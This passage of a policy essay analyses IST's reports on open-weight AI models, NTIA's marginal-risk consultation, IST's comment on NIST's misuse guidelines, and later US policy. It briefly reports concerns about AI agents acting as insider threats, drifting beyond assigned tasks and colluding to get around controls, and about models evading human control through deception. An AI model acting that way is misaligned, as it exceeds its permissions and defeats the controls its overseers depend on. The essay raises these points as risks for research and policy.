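Open weights do benefit research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what filtering does, which is much harder through an API. The argument about systems is convincing for a bank or a hospital, which has good reason to install filters, but much less so for the fraud gang, which controls its own system and will leave them out. François and colleagues mostly address developers who want to use open models responsibly, while Kangeter was writing about people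 who don't. Several people in François's group also worked for companies that publish models, including Meta and Mistral, though that doesn't make their case wrong.

The comparison with security tools depends on how quickly defenders can act. Attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws, but it helps defenders only if they fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

### How long defenders have

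If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, the time until an open model catches up is a warning period. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

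The gap in hacking ability appears to be longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were not yet public, so the gap may have shrunk since.

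Defenders therefore have between three and seven months after a closed model shows a new ability. A large software company can use that time to search its own code with the closed model and repair what it finds. The owners of old or neglected systems will struggle to do the same. One country can also achieve little by restricting its own developers. Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi, so if Amazon had kept it private, people could still have downloaded a more capable model from China.

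Even a long warning period doesn't give defenders months to deal with each new flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Closing the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users means shipping updates faster, which is a job for software makers and is not on IST's list.

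## IST's advice to US agencies and what became of it

### The consultation on open weights

In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful AI models with widely available weights and to send him policy recommendations. The job went to the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. IST publicly welcomed the order on November 1.

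The order was about "dual-use foundation models". Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, and it must either be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it becomes good at them. It qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards. The order gives three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first is the danger that Kangeter's five areas of malicious use leave out.

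NTIA set out its nine main questions in February 2024 in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Many covered the same ground as IST's work. NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of private ones, whether safeguards can work once weights are public, and whether anyone can regain control of a released model. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether hosting services such as Hugging Face should refuse models that fail safety standards.

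NTIA cited the 2023 access report in three footnotes. Footnote 2 cites it, along with Solaiman's earlier paper, on the growth of open models. Footnote 14 cites only this report for the statement that public weights and ever cheaper fine-tuning create opportunities for malicious actors. Footnote 15 cites it again on the danger that unmonitored models will make it easier to produce fake intimate images and mass disinformation. Brammer's ratings are weak evidence of harm, but the $200 experiment she cites supports the point about cheap fine-tuning.

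These citations are IST's documented contribution to the consultation. NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments and quotes many of them in the 286 endnotes of its final report, none of which cites IST. IST's overview of its AI work, *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI*, doesn't mention a comment to NTIA either. NTIA stopped taking comments on March 27, 2024, more than two months before IST published the lifecycle report, so no commenter could have drawn on Kangeter's finished list of measures.

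### What counts as a marginal risk

NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). They rest on the idea of marginal risk. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, had urged NTIA to use it and defined it as the extent to which open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Commenters generally agreed with this approach. NTIA turned it into three conditions, which apply to benefits as well as risks:

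1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, including AI models too small or too weak to meet the order's definition.
3. The risk comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with the weights that are out there.

The third condition matters mainly for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

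A new open model that writes convincing phishing emails may meet the first condition, because a closed model's developer can block some requests and close accounts. It may meet the second if it writes better or cheaper emails than a person with a template. But if last year's open models write emails that are just as good, the new model fails the third, and keeping it private would protect nobody from phishing. A model that could guide a hobbyist through making a weapon, when nothing else available could, would meet all three.

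NTIA found few risks that clearly qualified on the evidence available in mid-2024. It judged that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from sources on the internet. It added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. For cyberattacks, it thought the most significant near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people. This partly supported Kangeter, who had included fraud among his five areas.

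### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to show that they would never be appropriate. A ban would also hamper safety research, might push talent and investment abroad, and would do nothing about models from countries without a similar ban. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech.

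Monitoring was to have three steps. The government would first collect evidence by doing and funding research, encouraging audits (or requiring them where it had the authority), and deciding which models should be tested before their weights became public. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds set for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would consider restricting access or taking other action.

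An appendix shows how this might work for the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. Experts would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Their answers would lead to possible responses. In the table, "models" means restricting certain classes of model, "materials" means restricting sales of the weapon's materials, and "fine-tuning" means controls on customising closed models with, for example, biological data.

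| Source of the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
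| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the method and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. The grid is still more useful to an official than either of IST's reports, because it links findings to responses. It also shows that the best response to a dangerous model may be a measure that doesn't involve the model.

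The plan's main weakness is that evidence of a serious risk might come too late. NTIA acknowledged that, without better research and monitoring, the evidence might appear only after someone had released the model that posed the risk. It proposed watching closed models for early warning, and wanted the government to measure what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one.

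By late 2026, estimates by Epoch AI and Raschka put that runway at about three to seven months. NTIA took nine months from the order to publish its final report, which concluded that it needed more evidence. To act in time, a government would need its thresholds, testers and legal powers in place beforehand. In 2024, NTIA said the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

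### Marginal risk against IST's access scale

The step from an API to full openness on IST's access scale roughly matches NTIA's first condition, but the scale has no equivalent of the other two. Every fully open foundation model gets a "high" for malicious use, regardless of how capable it is or what criminals can already do with search engines and older models.

Marginal risk is the better test for anyone writing a law. Restrictions burden researchers and small companies, and they are justified only if they prevent harm that would otherwise happen. A high rating on IST's scale can't show that they would. The test also requires people who want restrictions to specify what a new model would let an attacker do.

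The case for IST's scale is strongest when a developer has to decide before there is good evidence. NTIA itself called marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify. If the government must measure a risk before it can act, uncertainty will usually lead to release, which is permanent. A developer can at least use IST's scale to identify which decisions are irreversible.

Assessing marginal risk can also miss danger that builds up gradually. Each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a long series of releases could add up to a great danger even if no single release added much. NTIA partly anticipated this, and warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Its three conditions don't limit this accumulated risk, but its weapons grid does. The grid is based on what a person can do with the model,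 rather than how much more they can do than last year, so a series of small increases would eventually cross one of its thresholds.

NTIA and Kangeter also disagree about where to act. For open models, Kangeter would put most of the effort into the development stage. NTIA thought that the most effective measures would in many cases come "downstream of the model weights", and it listed better filters for targeted phishing, moderation on online platforms, limits on physical materials and help for victims. NTIA has the better argument on fraud, since a gang with its own copy of a model still has to get past email filters and banks. On biological weapons, the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give Kangeter some support, though NTIA's list also includes limiting access to datasets on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

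### The comment to NIST

IST did write to another part of the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which produces technical standards and guidance. NIST's AI Safety Institute had drafted voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. On March 14, 2025, IST's chief trust officer, Steve Kelly, sent comments on the second draft. IST published the comments as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

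Kelly first asked NIST to reconsider its account of a model's life cycle, which came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's stages can overlap and need not follow in order. Kelly thought this would make it harder to match a measure to the right stage, and offered IST's seven stages instead. The objection is weak, because developers do retrain models after release and go back to collect more data, and some of IST's own measures don't fit in a single stage. In the compliance report it published the same month, IST lists a security programme and a compliance team under model architecture, with a note that both apply to every later stage as well.

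His best suggestion was a new Practice 6.6, under which organisations would check whether their measures against misuse work. They would record the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed at first and why measures failed, then improve their methods and share what they learned with other companies in the supply chain. These records would eventually provide the estimates of effectiveness that Kangeter's list lacks. The practice suits a model behind an API better than an open model, whose developer has no logs and would have to rely on hosting companies, police reports and outside researchers.

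Kelly also raised two problems with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The first is liability, because as agents act on the results of earlier decisions, and on one another's, the outcome becomes less closely tied to what the original deployer intended, and it is harder to say who is responsible. The second is that a model can itself be an insider threat, a term that normally means an employee who abuses legitimate access. Kelly described agents that have permission to work inside a system, drift beyond their assigned task and perhaps collude with other agents to get around controls. He called this an emerging area of research and suggested that NIST cover it under monitoring and response.

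Because the guidelines were voluntary, Kelly added a business case for following them. He argued that companies with good compliance would face fewer lawsuits and fines, do better in government contracting, attract staff and investors, and keep their customers. The point about government purchasing is the most convincing. The compliance report, which makes the case more fully, gives the example of a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. The order led the government to require cloud services to have logging switched on by default, and default logging then became standard across the industry.

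Other parts of the business case have weaker support. Kelly cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled their profit impact from AI compared with those without one, but well-run companies may be better both at responsible AI and at profiting from AI. The claim about attracting staff rests on the working group's own experience. The business case is weakest for the most worrying risks of open models. If a stranger uses a downloaded model for fraud, the victim bears the loss, and the developer may never lose a customer over it.

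The letter makes no recommendation about open-weight models. The word "openness" appears in it only in the title of Kangeter's report. Kelly took the seven stages and ideas on monitoring from that report but left out its central advice on open models.

### From misuse to compliance

The two *Navigating AI Compliance* reports apply IST's method to another of the six risks from 2023, compliance failure. In the first, Tkeshelashvili and Saade studied eleven failures in other industries, among them the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the false claims of the blood-testing company Theranos and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They also interviewed more than 20 experts and held two closed meetings. They sorted the failures into three kinds:

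- Institutional: leaders do not commit to compliance or set up the policies and structures for it.
- Procedural: an organisation has policies, but its procedures and staff training do not match them.
- Performance: an employee does not follow the process, or an automated system does not work as intended.

The cases yield sensible lessons. OceanGate, for instance, never put its Titan submersible through the usual outside safety review, and Tkeshelashvili and Saade conclude that AI companies should let outside experts test their models. But the cases are all famous disasters, so readers can't tell from them how many successful companies took the same shortcuts. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also define compliance failure very broadly, to include departures from laws, government guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments and a company's own policies, even confidential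 ones that outsiders can't read and so can't check for violations.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade draw a lesson about openness from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Microsoft lets trusted security companies run software in the core of Windows, and a faulty product from one of them, CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers. Apple doesn't give outside software that kind of access, so Macs were unaffected, though their users have less freedom to customise them. The lesson is fair as a point about reliability but applies poorly to open-weight models, because Windows is a closed product that Microsoft can still repair, and the fault came from a trusted partner rather than an attacker.

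*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) turns these lessons into 39 measures, 22 technical and 17 policy. It arranges them by the seven stages and marks the kinds of failure each one addresses. Many are new to IST's work, such as "data cards" and "model cards" (short public documents on what a model learned from, what it is for and how it performed in tests), watermarks in a model's output, and a system for recording and reporting incidents. Some older measures have moved, including anomaly detection, which is now under model architecture, as Kangeter's wording had suggested it should be, and bug bounties, which have gone from policy to technical.

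Tkeshelashvili and Saade want exceptionally capable models to pass safety tests before deployment, much as cars go through crash tests. This measure comes closer to a decision about release than anything on Kangeter's list. But they would have companies' own compliance teams start setting the tests, and a company that wants to publish its model has a reason to set easy ones. They also keep Kangeter's description of deployment, which is about servers and APIs, so it is unclear whether publishing the weights would count.

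They accept that organisations may not always be able to adopt all 39 measures, and advise them to choose based on how they will use AI and what could go wrong. This advice suits a hospital or bank trying to follow the rules, but it does little to stop the people Kangeter wrote about, who have no interest in complying.

### After the change of administration

On January 20, 2025, before Kelly wrote to NIST, President Trump revoked the order that had started NTIA's consultation. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that moved from monitoring, which NTIA had chosen, towards the option of promoting openness. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their weights, called for government support for open models, and assigned NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them.

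Some of what NTIA had proposed still went ahead. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, it tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart, which was close to the public testing before release that NTIA had recommended. Such testing provides information about a model but doesn't restrict its weights. NTIA had warned that restrictions on weights would depend largely on agreement between countries, and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company.

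It is hard to credit IST with any of this. NTIA used IST's 2023 study to describe the problem, but chose a different way to measure risk and took a different view of where to act. IST's attention had also shifted. In April 2026, the newest entry on its *AI foundation models* page was the March 2025 funding announcement, though the page is incomplete and omits the lifecycle report and the letter to NIST. The projects IST listed there included a survey of national security professionals and a task force on AI security.
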